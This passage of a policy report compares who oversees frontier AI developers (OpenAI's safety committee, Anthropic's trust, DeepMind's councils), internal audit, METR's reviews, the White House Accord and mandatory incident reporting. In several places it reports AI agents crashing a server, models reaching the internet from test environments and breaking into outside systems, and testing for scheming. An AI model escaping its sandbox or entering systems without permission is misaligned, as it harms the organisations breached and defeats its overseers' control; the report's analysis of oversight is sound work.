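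The committee's weakest point is how its members are appointed and removed. It is a committee of the nonprofit's board, and nearly all of that board's members are also directors of the company. In September 2026, shortly before a new appointment, Not For Private Gain counted Kolter as the only exception. Altman sits on both boards. Most of the directors with authority over the committee's membership therefore also answer for the company's performance. California requires the committee's chair to stay off the company's board. The agreement names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but doesn't guarantee that he keeps the post.

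The agreement appears to give the committee generous resources. The company must give the nonprofit the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The nonprofit also has a stake in the company worth close to $200 billion, so it loses money if a delay lowers the company's value. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give out grants. The committee's members are part-time. Two directors who joined both boards in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles as customers on its website.

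Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He receives the information that the board regularly receives, and any other safety information it is given. These rights don't give him information that staff have kept from the directors. The safety committee's power to stop a release partly makes up for this, because the committee can withhold approval until it gets an answer.

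The committee has used that leverage. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for information or data before a final review had delayed a model many other times. He said these interventions had met no pushback. No outright refusal is on the public record, and Not For Private Gain noted the lack of detail about when and why the committee had acted. It is also unclear whether the committee took part in the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra.

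Two formal delays in about twenty months could mean that the company brings problems to the committee early enough to fix them, or that the committee seldom asks for anything burdensome. The sworn testimony is better evidence than a press release, but it came from the committee's own chair.

It is also unclear which decisions the approval right covers, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that creates it. During the events that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations three days after AI agents had crashed one of its internal servers. The committee could have kept the tests from restarting if "safety and security" covers a decision like that, but if it covers only releases, the committee had no say until the models were ready for the public.

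### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that OpenAI was not looking only for reassurance.

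Christiano is not a complete outsider. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, and was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Few people know enough to oversee a frontier developer, and many of those who do have worked for one.

Christiano's appointment also helps OpenAI meet a deadline. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reports that Delaware required at least two members of the nonprofit's board, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the restructuring. Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so he appears to fill the second place. It is less clear whether he meets California's requirement, which calls for a "current" nonprofit director to serve only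 on that board, because he was not a director when OpenAI signed. In either case, two directors cannot outvote the others.

Christiano also advises the US government on technology, and has recused himself from the parts of that work that involve OpenAI. This keeps someone who oversees OpenAI from influencing how the government treats it. Some conflict of interest remains, because government decisions about Anthropic or Google also affect OpenAI. The government also loses his advice on OpenAI, one of the developers it most needs to understand.

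Christiano asked readers not to take his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He wrote that the world should judge OpenAI and every other developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results". That test is harder to pass than the five questions, most of which concern formal powers. The delays that Kolter described would pass it only if outsiders could confirm what the committee asked for and what the company changed in response.

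### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic placed its safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, outside the board of directors. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets its trustees elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) presents the trust as the company's main innovation on that legal form.

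Anthropic says its existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. Management can give its opinion of a candidate, but the trustees decide. Trustees serve one-year terms. A group that picks its own successors can keep its values for a long time, but it can also grow too friendly with the company, and nobody outside has a vote to correct that.

The trust's influence over the board has grown. At the end of 2023 it elected one of the five directors. In April 2026 it appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees made up a majority of the board.

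The majority lasted only until May, when another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, lists three trust directors as of early October: Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Other shareholders also had three, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The seventh seat was still empty. Because the chief executive breaks ties, Dario Amodei would normally have had the deciding vote for more than four months if the trust's directors had opposed the other three over a model. The trust could have prevented this by filling the empty seat.

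Shareholders can change the arrangement, but exactly how has been hard to establish. When Anthropic set up the trust, it allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation, which requires the trust's agreement to convert its stock into ordinary shares. The override would therefore have to be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time, so outsiders couldn't check how well the trustees were protected from the shareholders.

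### What Anthropic's securities filing discloses

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October for a planned sale of shares to the public, describes who will control the company after the sale. The trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the board. Members of the public will get one vote per share, and employees will receive stock that votes only on certain matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a single share, called Class F, with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

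The trust and the founders can therefore choose the whole board between them. This protects Anthropic well against investors who want faster releases, the kind of pressure that helped defeat OpenAI's board in 2023, but it protects the trust much less against the founders.

The trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a seventh, who could break a tie, according to *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, Head Topics' rewrite of a CTV News report. The board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove the seventh director, and the founders are expected to control that committee, according to the same article. On this account, the trust can't form a board majority that the founders' committee opposes.

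The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic founder Daniela Amodei will sit on the company's nominating committee. That committee can limit the trust's formal control. Nasdaq normally requires companies to choose independent directors for this role, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the trust has the power to elect most of its board.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders can also overrule the trust, but only together with the employees. If the founders turned against the trust, its survival would depend on the employees. OpenAI's employees took the chief executive's side in 2023, when they had valuable shares to protect. Anthropic's employees may care more about safety than most, but at the company's expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, they would also have a lot to lose.

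Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. But if AI advances as fast as Anthropic expects, many of the most dangerous release decisions could come while the founders are still there.

The trustees have little direct power over releases. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise reports that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The exception is a risk report that relies on marginal risk, which both the trust and the board must approve. Otherwise, the trustees must persuade or replace the directors they elected, and a model could be on sale before they finish.

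Those directors also have divided duties because, as directors of a public benefit corporation, they must balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. OpenAI's rule is stricter because its directors must set aside stockholders' interests on safety questions. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor quoted by Head Topics, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account on safety only to a limited extent. Sarah Kreps of Cornell expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

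Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose current members are Narasimhan and Liddell. There is no public record of this committee or the trust blocking a release. Dario Amodei announced the November 2026 pause on releases.

According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees can also request an outside review of a risk report. Neither right lets them question whichever staff or see whichever test results they choose. Limited expertise could also constrain the trustees. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Even trustees with no money at stake may find it hard to contradict the engineers who tested a model.

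The trust's stock has no economic rights, so the trustees don't profit when the company does. The stock also gives the trust no income, so any money for staff or expert advice has to come from somewhere else.

### Google DeepMind's review bodies

Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no separate nonprofit or trust above it. In 2025 its safety framework named several internal councils that could review the company's response to a dangerous capability, including an AGI Safety Council and a Responsibility and Safety Council. The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found it unclear which body could halt a deployment without the executives.

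The councils may have stopped models without any publicity, so the finding doesn't prove that they are powerless. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it can afford to delay a model more easily than a company that sells little besides AI models. But council members who are Google employees depend on its management for their jobs and pay, and a council that needs an executive's agreement to stop a release can only advise against it.

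Uncertainty about who can stop a model is a problem for an engineer who believes the model is dangerous, and for anyone trying to establish responsibility after an accident. The directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, have authority over the whole group, but AI safety is one of many things they oversee.

### The five answers compared

OpenAI's committee has the most direct power over releases, but it is closely tied to the directors who run the company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of management but have less power over any particular model. A board with both strengths would need members who can stop a release themselves and whom the company's directors can't replace. Meta's Oversight Board comes closer to this, but only for individual pieces of content.

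| Question | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google DeepMind's councils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the members? | The nonprofit's board, most of whose members also direct the company | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Google's management |
| Who can remove them? | The nonprofit's board; California must get notice of material changes to the committee's authority | The trustees decide who serves after each one-year term; founders and employees together can overrule the trust | Google's management |
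| Who pays? | The nonprofit, whose wealth is largely OpenAI stock; the company must supply staff and services | Trustees have no stake in Anthropic, and the trust's stock brings in no income | Google, as employer |
| Can they stop a release? | Yes; two formal requests for delay and no known refusal | Directly only when a risk report relies on marginal risk; otherwise through the directors they elect | Unclear without the executives |
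| Can they demand information? | The chair receives what the company's board receives; the committee can withhold approval until it learns more | Advance notice of some actions; outside review of risk reports on request | Members work inside the company; their formal rights are unclear |

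## What a board can see and what outsiders can check

A board's right to demand information is useful only if its members know what to ask for. OpenAI's safety committee can withhold its approval until it gets an answer, but its members can't ask about a warning they have never heard of. People outside the company are in a weaker position because they usually have no right to an answer.

The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a board of directors. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If any of these parts is missing, the relationship is weaker than accountability, so a company that publishes a report but takes no questions is being open without being accountable to its readers.

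Managers at a frontier developer answer to the board, but the board can't hold them accountable when directors don't learn what the staff know. The company as a whole might also answer to the public, or to a government acting for it, but this requires outsiders to be able to see what the board knew and why it decided as it did.

Safety warnings at OpenAI may have failed to reach the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the warnings stopped with the executives, the directors could not have acted on them, whatever their formal powers.

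### How internal audit could inform the board

Banks, listed companies and public bodies typically have an internal audit team that reports directly to the board, so that information can reach the board without going through managers. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered how a frontier developer might set one up. Developers already pay for some outside checks, such as tests of particular dangerous abilities and security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that these covered a company's governance or whether it follows its own safety framework.

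A chief audit executive heads the team and proposes a plan, usually for the next year, based on where the company's risks are greatest. The board approves the plan. The auditors then collect evidence, report their findings to the directors, and later check whether managers have fixed the problems. A manager whose team fails an audit therefore has much less chance to make the findings sound less serious before the board hears them.

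The EU's code of practice requires developers that have signed it to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management works, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It doesn't specify who should do the assessing. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit as one answer and set out four choices.

| Choice | Options | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| What to audit | The models; the systems around them; the company's governance | Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger but go out of date fastest |
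| Who does the work | Employees; employees with outside specialists; an outside firm | Outsiders look more independent, but secrets have to leave the company |
| How often | Yearly; quarterly or twice a year; when something happens; continuously | Fresher findings take up more of the safety teams' time |
| What auditors can see | Policies and charts; procedures; interviews and incident records; logs, code and the models themselves | Fuller access supports firmer conclusions but makes leaks more dangerous |

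An audit of governance examines who has the authority to release a model, whether problems reach those people, and whether the company keeps its published commitments. It is the cheapest kind of audit, and its findings stay current because reporting lines change slowly, but it can give false comfort. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures, yet it left known software flaws unpatched and attackers used them. An audit of systems would test the controls themselves, for example whether monitoring raises an alarm and whether anyone responds.

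Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixed team of employees and outside specialists. Employees know the company and can look at secret material without taking it outside, but critics may accuse them of reviewing their own work, and an engineer who helped design a safeguard shouldn't audit it soon afterwards. An outside firm avoids that problem but may have a conflict of interest if it also sells the developer consultancy or tools. A company with its own chief audit executive can bring in specialists for particular reviews and keep the most sensitive evidence in-house.

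Completing audits in time is harder. Most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major frontier models came out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could be three releases behind before the next audit was due. They recommend more frequent audits after incidents or unexpected gains in ability, and rapid reviews for sudden problems. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, whereas OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations three days after AI agents had crashed one of its servers. Internal auditors could tell directors afterwards that the decision to restart had bypassed proper checks, but they could hardly have warned them in time to prevent it.

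How much the board can rely on auditors depends on what the auditors can access. If they see only policies, they can judge whether a safeguard is well designed but not whether it works. The paper gives the example of the 737 MAX, where Boeing had documented procedures but audits of actual practice found systematic failures to follow them. The most sensitive evidence requires special arrangements. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI models for scheming, it could read the models' private reasoning only for a limited time and at a limited rate. If a company can't allow even that, auditors should state that they are giving only limited assurance, according to professional standards.

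Much of the best evidence about daily practice comes from interviews, so internal audit works only if employees feel free to talk.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said that an investigation had found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

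The company has a serious interest in confidentiality. Safety researchers handle details of unreleased models that could help attackers or competitors, and a developer that couldn't trust its staff with those details would probably also give fewer outsiders access.

The three researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, gave their side the following week in a letter titled *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to the directors' Safety and Security Committee, the managers' Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They write that OpenAI was writing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by humans. They write that he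 had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

In Wang's case, by contrast, an executive had given her access to an email account for recruiting, and IT failed to remove the access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information to the press about a supposed new model design. They said rumours were circulating about a board-level memo, and nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them.

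Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company, including the ongoing, employee-like access that Sam Altman had offered evaluators on 12 September. They also asked it not to go ahead with developments that would make models harder to monitor, to reaffirm its open culture, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

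Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI holds the findings of the investigation and both sides have an interest in their own version. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since the company could be right that someone broke a rule, and that person could still have acted in good faith if the rules were changing from week to week. The request for clear rules is therefore persuasive whichever side one believes. OpenAI partly met the first request in November by signing agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR.

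The effect on the remaining staff may matter more to the directors than the merits of the three cases. According to the letter, employees have become afraid to speak and to work with outsiders as they used to. An engineer who has seen three colleagues dismissed, and doesn't know exactly what they did wrong, has a reason to keep a worry within the team. The directors could ask for the investigation's findings and judge them, but they have no comparable way to discover concerns that staff decide not to raise.

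### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In 2026, Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to study whether AI had begun to speed up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI accelerates research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems).

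In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this figure more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above two plausible. Using numbers from the private report, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

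The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic had tied security and monitoring measures to the figure. It also gave the public a firmer answer than its own analysis supported. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the August report understated how much AI was accelerating the work.

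METR based this judgement on about eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and of spending on AI agents, staff surveys, internal documents and about 15 interviews with key employees. The interviews did not cover particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information that METR wanted. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so it checked the company's records rather than running its own tests.

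METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It subjectively estimated that Anthropic's use of AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up.

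METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including an analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Their agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any information that wasn't already public. METR could disclose the removals and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

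Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for safety policy, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the danger METR was worried about. This is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but it doesn't justify withholding it from everyone in government. Mowshowitz takes up journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see the full report.

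Five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models. It is unclear how much METR influenced the change, since McCandlish had already promised a new analysis.

### Checks that depend on the company's consent

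METR's work at Anthropic shows that evaluators who need a company's permission can still challenge it in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment for evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. However, it accepts access and free use of models from the companies it evaluates, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them.

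Companies don't always use their power over publication. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole text of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it removed nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in an earlier pilot, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Except where that report noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

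However, the company had to agree to each review and to its terms, which changed from one review to the next. Because reviews are voluntary, the most reassuring ones may come from the companies that least need them. A developer with worse news than Anthropic's could choose not to invite reviewers, and the public would have no findings to discuss.

The invitation for an outside review did not have to come from anyone responsible for overseeing management. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report, but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

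Consent also affects when findings are published. METR's finding about the July models appeared in November, nearly four months later. If Anthropic really was moving at twice its earlier pace, in that time it made progress that would previously have taken more than seven months.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a self-policing agreement. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. Through the accord, the US government tried to make outside checks a normal part of the industry without requiring them by law. Polls at the time of the announcement showed wide distrust of AI companies. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

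The Accord's commitments fit on one page. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that the Accord sets out for companies training and deploying frontier models.

| Layer | What it does | Who receives its findings |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems | The board committee |
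| Internal checking team | Tests whether the controls work and sees that problems get fixed | The board committee |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work | The board committee |
| Independent committee of the board | Oversees the other three and ensures that the company fixes what they find | Nobody outside the company |

The first layer applies during training as well as after release. This improves on rules that start at launch, because most of the breaches that alarmed the public in 2026 happened during tests. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents.

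The second and fourth layers together resemble the internal audit that Gomez and colleagues propose. A company that carried them out properly would considerably narrow the first gap, because directors would hear from the people who run the controls and, separately, from those who check them. The change could be larger at Google than at OpenAI, which already has a directors' committee that can halt a release.

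The second gap remains because every report the Accord calls for stops at the company's own board. Suppose an outside auditor finds that a developer can't reliably keep its models from reaching the internet. The auditor tells the committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes the fault. If the committee decides the repair can wait until after a launch, the Accord gives the auditor nobody else to tell. Officials, competitors with the same weakness and the organisations the model might break into could all remain unaware of it. METR's agreement with Anthropic at least allowed METR to tell the public when important evidence was missing, but the Accord promises nothing similar.

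In Bovens's terms, the Accord creates a forum inside each company but none outside it. The committee can question managers and, if it has the authority, stop them, but nobody can question the committee itself, and a company that never sets one up faces no penalty. Mascellino reports that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump told reporters it was morally binding. A company that broke its word might be embarrassed, but only if outsiders found out, and they would not see the reports that might contain the evidence.

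The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and set common standards. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. Competitors would run much less antitrust risk if a law required them to adopt a safety standard than if they agreed on one among themselves.

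### The 2023 commitments and the case for starting voluntarily

President Biden had obtained similar promises, also without penalties for breaking them, from fifteen companies in July and September 2023. These included five of the six companies that signed the Accord. The exception was xAI, which Musk had only just launched. All fifteen promised to have their models tested before release, partly by independent experts, to share information about managing risks with governments and one another, and to report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limitations.

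The Accord adds a continuing audit of controls and a committee of directors, which go well beyond the pre-release tests in the 2023 commitments, but it drops the promises to inform governments and the public. The companies that made the 2023 commitments meant them to last until regulation covered much the same issues. Three years later, Crowell & Moring point out, models are much more powerful and Congress is still considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes many of the Accord's principles. The Accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its measures into law.

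The agreement's supporters want different things from it. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and he praised the companies' self-policing. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, treated the agreement as an achievement in itself because the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu.

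Huang made a commercial argument for safety, that "safety is how trust is earned". A company that wants customers to hand their work to AI agents has a strong reason to keep those agents under control. The argument is strongest for faults that customers can notice, and weaker for rare dangers that only the company's own tests have revealed and for harm to people who aren't customers.

Beginning with promises also has practical advantages. Six executives can agree in an afternoon to hire auditors, while Congress may take years to pass a bill. Gomez and colleagues describe the standards and tests for frontier AI as still at an early stage, so a detailed law written now could require every developer to use techniques that soon prove useless. On this view, companies should try different kinds of audit first, and legislators should later require the ones that worked.

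That is a reasonable way to write a law if legislators can see the results. Under the Accord, each board would learn how well its own company's audits had gone, but Congress would learn only what the companies chose to tell it. It might hear much more about the audits that went well than about those that missed something.

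## The case for and against mandatory reporting

Under the White House Accord, each company decides what Congress hears about its safety audits, and mandatory reporting would take that choice away. The case for mandatory reporting depends on officials being able to use what they learn. Most objections concern what else might happen to the information or to the companies that supply it.

The United States has tried mandatory reporting once. In January 2024, some AI developers had to start giving the Commerce Department safety test results and other details before releasing models that posed national security risks, according to Axios' *Biden administration is officially collecting safety information from some AI model operators* (2024). The department imposed the requirement under President Biden's executive order on AI, using a 1950 law that gives presidents some control over the economy.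 It declined to say which companies had to comply. Industry groups complained that government review would slow innovation, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The original proposal

While that order was in force, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) described what a full reporting system might look like in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind. They wanted reports to make people aware of risks, push developers towards safer practices and help policymakers understand the technology well enough to regulate it. The AI Incident Database already held more than 2,000 reports, but they covered only harm caused by AI systems in use. Kolt and colleagues wanted reporting to also cover test results, signs of dangerous abilities and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not).

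Only government would learn how a developer builds its models, including the data and computing power for current and upcoming training. Government, other developers and independent experts would all see test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. A company would have to contribute its own reports to receive other developers' reports, so it couldn't study their mistakes while hiding its own. The two kinds of information overlap, because a new method of making models behave as intended is both a safety measure and a commercial asset. Kolt and colleagues don't settle who should see such a method.

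Developers could set up such a system voluntarily, perhaps by each paying a deposit and getting it back in stages for taking part in good faith. A law could instead punish false reports, protect companies from some of the legal consequences of honest ones, and pay for officials to read all the reports. The clear advantage of a law is that even the developer with the most to hide would have to take part.

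### Five arguments for a duty

The basic argument for mandatory reporting has three premises: developers hold information about dangers to the public, government can do something about those dangers that developers can't, and developers won't reliably share the information unless they have to. Few people dispute the first premise. The second is true of at least some dangers. For example, if a developer reported that a model had gained new biological or hacking abilities, national security experts could propose further tests, drawing on classified intelligence that no company has.

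The third premise is easier to dispute. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all volunteered bad news about their tests in 2026, but outsiders can't know how many incidents companies kept to themselves. Without a reporting duty, Anthropic didn't have to show officials the evidence it had removed from METR's report.

Reports can also give other developers an early warning. If a model escapes from its test environment through a fault in software that several developers use, the others remain exposed until someone tells them. The warning has to reach someone who can act on it before the next accident. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a bill in June 2026 that would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious cases, according to Gladewater Mirror's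 *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Seven days is quick for a government form, but AI companies can move faster. OpenAI restarted its tests three days after the server crash, so a report filed on the seventh day would have arrived too late for anyone to question that decision.

A third argument for mandatory reporting is that it gives lawmakers evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" for lawmakers. AI changes so fast that a rule written too early may lock in safeguards that don't work, while a rule written too late leaves people exposed. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease this problem. Companies choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, government bodies check the claims,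 and legislators use the results to write better rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the phrase "trust but verify", recommended this approach before the law passed.

This argument assumes that the reports contain useful evidence and that legislators will act on it. The first assumption is fairly safe if the reports are honest. In the year after SB 53 passed, models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. Details of such events would help a legislator decide which dangers to deal with first. The second assumption is weaker, because a legislature can treat each new report as a reason to wait for the next. Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say that California still needs stronger outside assessment and enough information on serious incidents. One of the report's writers is now at Anthropic, another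 is at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53, and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI.

When companies all answer the same questions in their reports, officials can also spot an unusual developer more easily. Suppose four companies each report between five and ten attempts by their models to leave a test environment, and a fifth reports none. The fifth may have better models, or it may not be looking for such attempts, and officials would know to ask it. The comparison works only if the companies define an attempt the same way and someone reads all five reports.

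Khan thinks Congress could set up published reports faster than any other part of OpenAI's blueprint, because it could model them on companies' existing reports, SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. However, these sources don't share definitions, thresholds or formats. Under the blueprint, each company would also write its own report and choose what to redact. Khan wants the law to specify what the reports must contain, name someone to rule on disputed redactions, and require companies to file an unredacted copy with a regulator.

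The fifth argument is that a reporting duty helps staff who want the company to disclose a fault. An engineer who asks for this is normally asking managers to do something that might hurt the business. Under a reporting duty, the same engineer can point out that silence would break the law, and the company's lawyers have a reason to agree. The argument assumes that staff notice problems their managers would prefer not to report, and that the law protects those who speak up. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law, would require anonymous internal reporting channels and forbid retaliation and contracts that stop staff from going to the authorities.

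Protection for people who report to government might not have helped Tomek Korbak in his dispute with OpenAI, because it may not cover what he told METR, a private body.

### When reporting discourages testing

A reporting duty could also backfire. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who must disclose their test results may avoid rigorous testing.

Suppose a safety test costs a company $1 million and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw. Fixing the flaw early saves the company $20 million. On average, the test saves 0.1 × $20 million = $2 million, twice its cost, so the company runs it.

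Suppose the company must report any flaw it finds, and that reporting costs it 15 in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Finding the flaw is then worth only 20 − 15 = 5, so the test is worth 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, half of what it costs. A company that cares only about money will stop testing, so a law meant to reveal flaws will leave everyone knowing less about them. More generally, if reporting costs R, the test pays only when 0.1 × (20 − R) is greater than 1, so R must be below 10.

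One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some penalties if it reports promptly and candidly. If this reduces the cost of reporting to 5, the test is worth 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, which again exceeds its cost. Another remedy is a duty to test, which leaves the cost of reporting at 15 but penalises skipping the test. Testing still loses the company 0.5 on average, so it will test if skipping would lose it more. A fine of 10 with a 10% chance of getting caught would be enough, because skipping would then lose it 1 on average.

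| Rule | Average value of the test | After paying 1 for the test | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 2 | Gains 1 | Tests |
| Duty to report, at a cost of 15 | 0.5 | Loses 0.5 | Skips the test |
| The same, plus a duty to test | 0.5 | Loses 0.5, but skipping loses 1 | Tests |
| Duty to report with a safe harbour, at a cost of 5 | 1.5 | Gains 0.5 | Tests |

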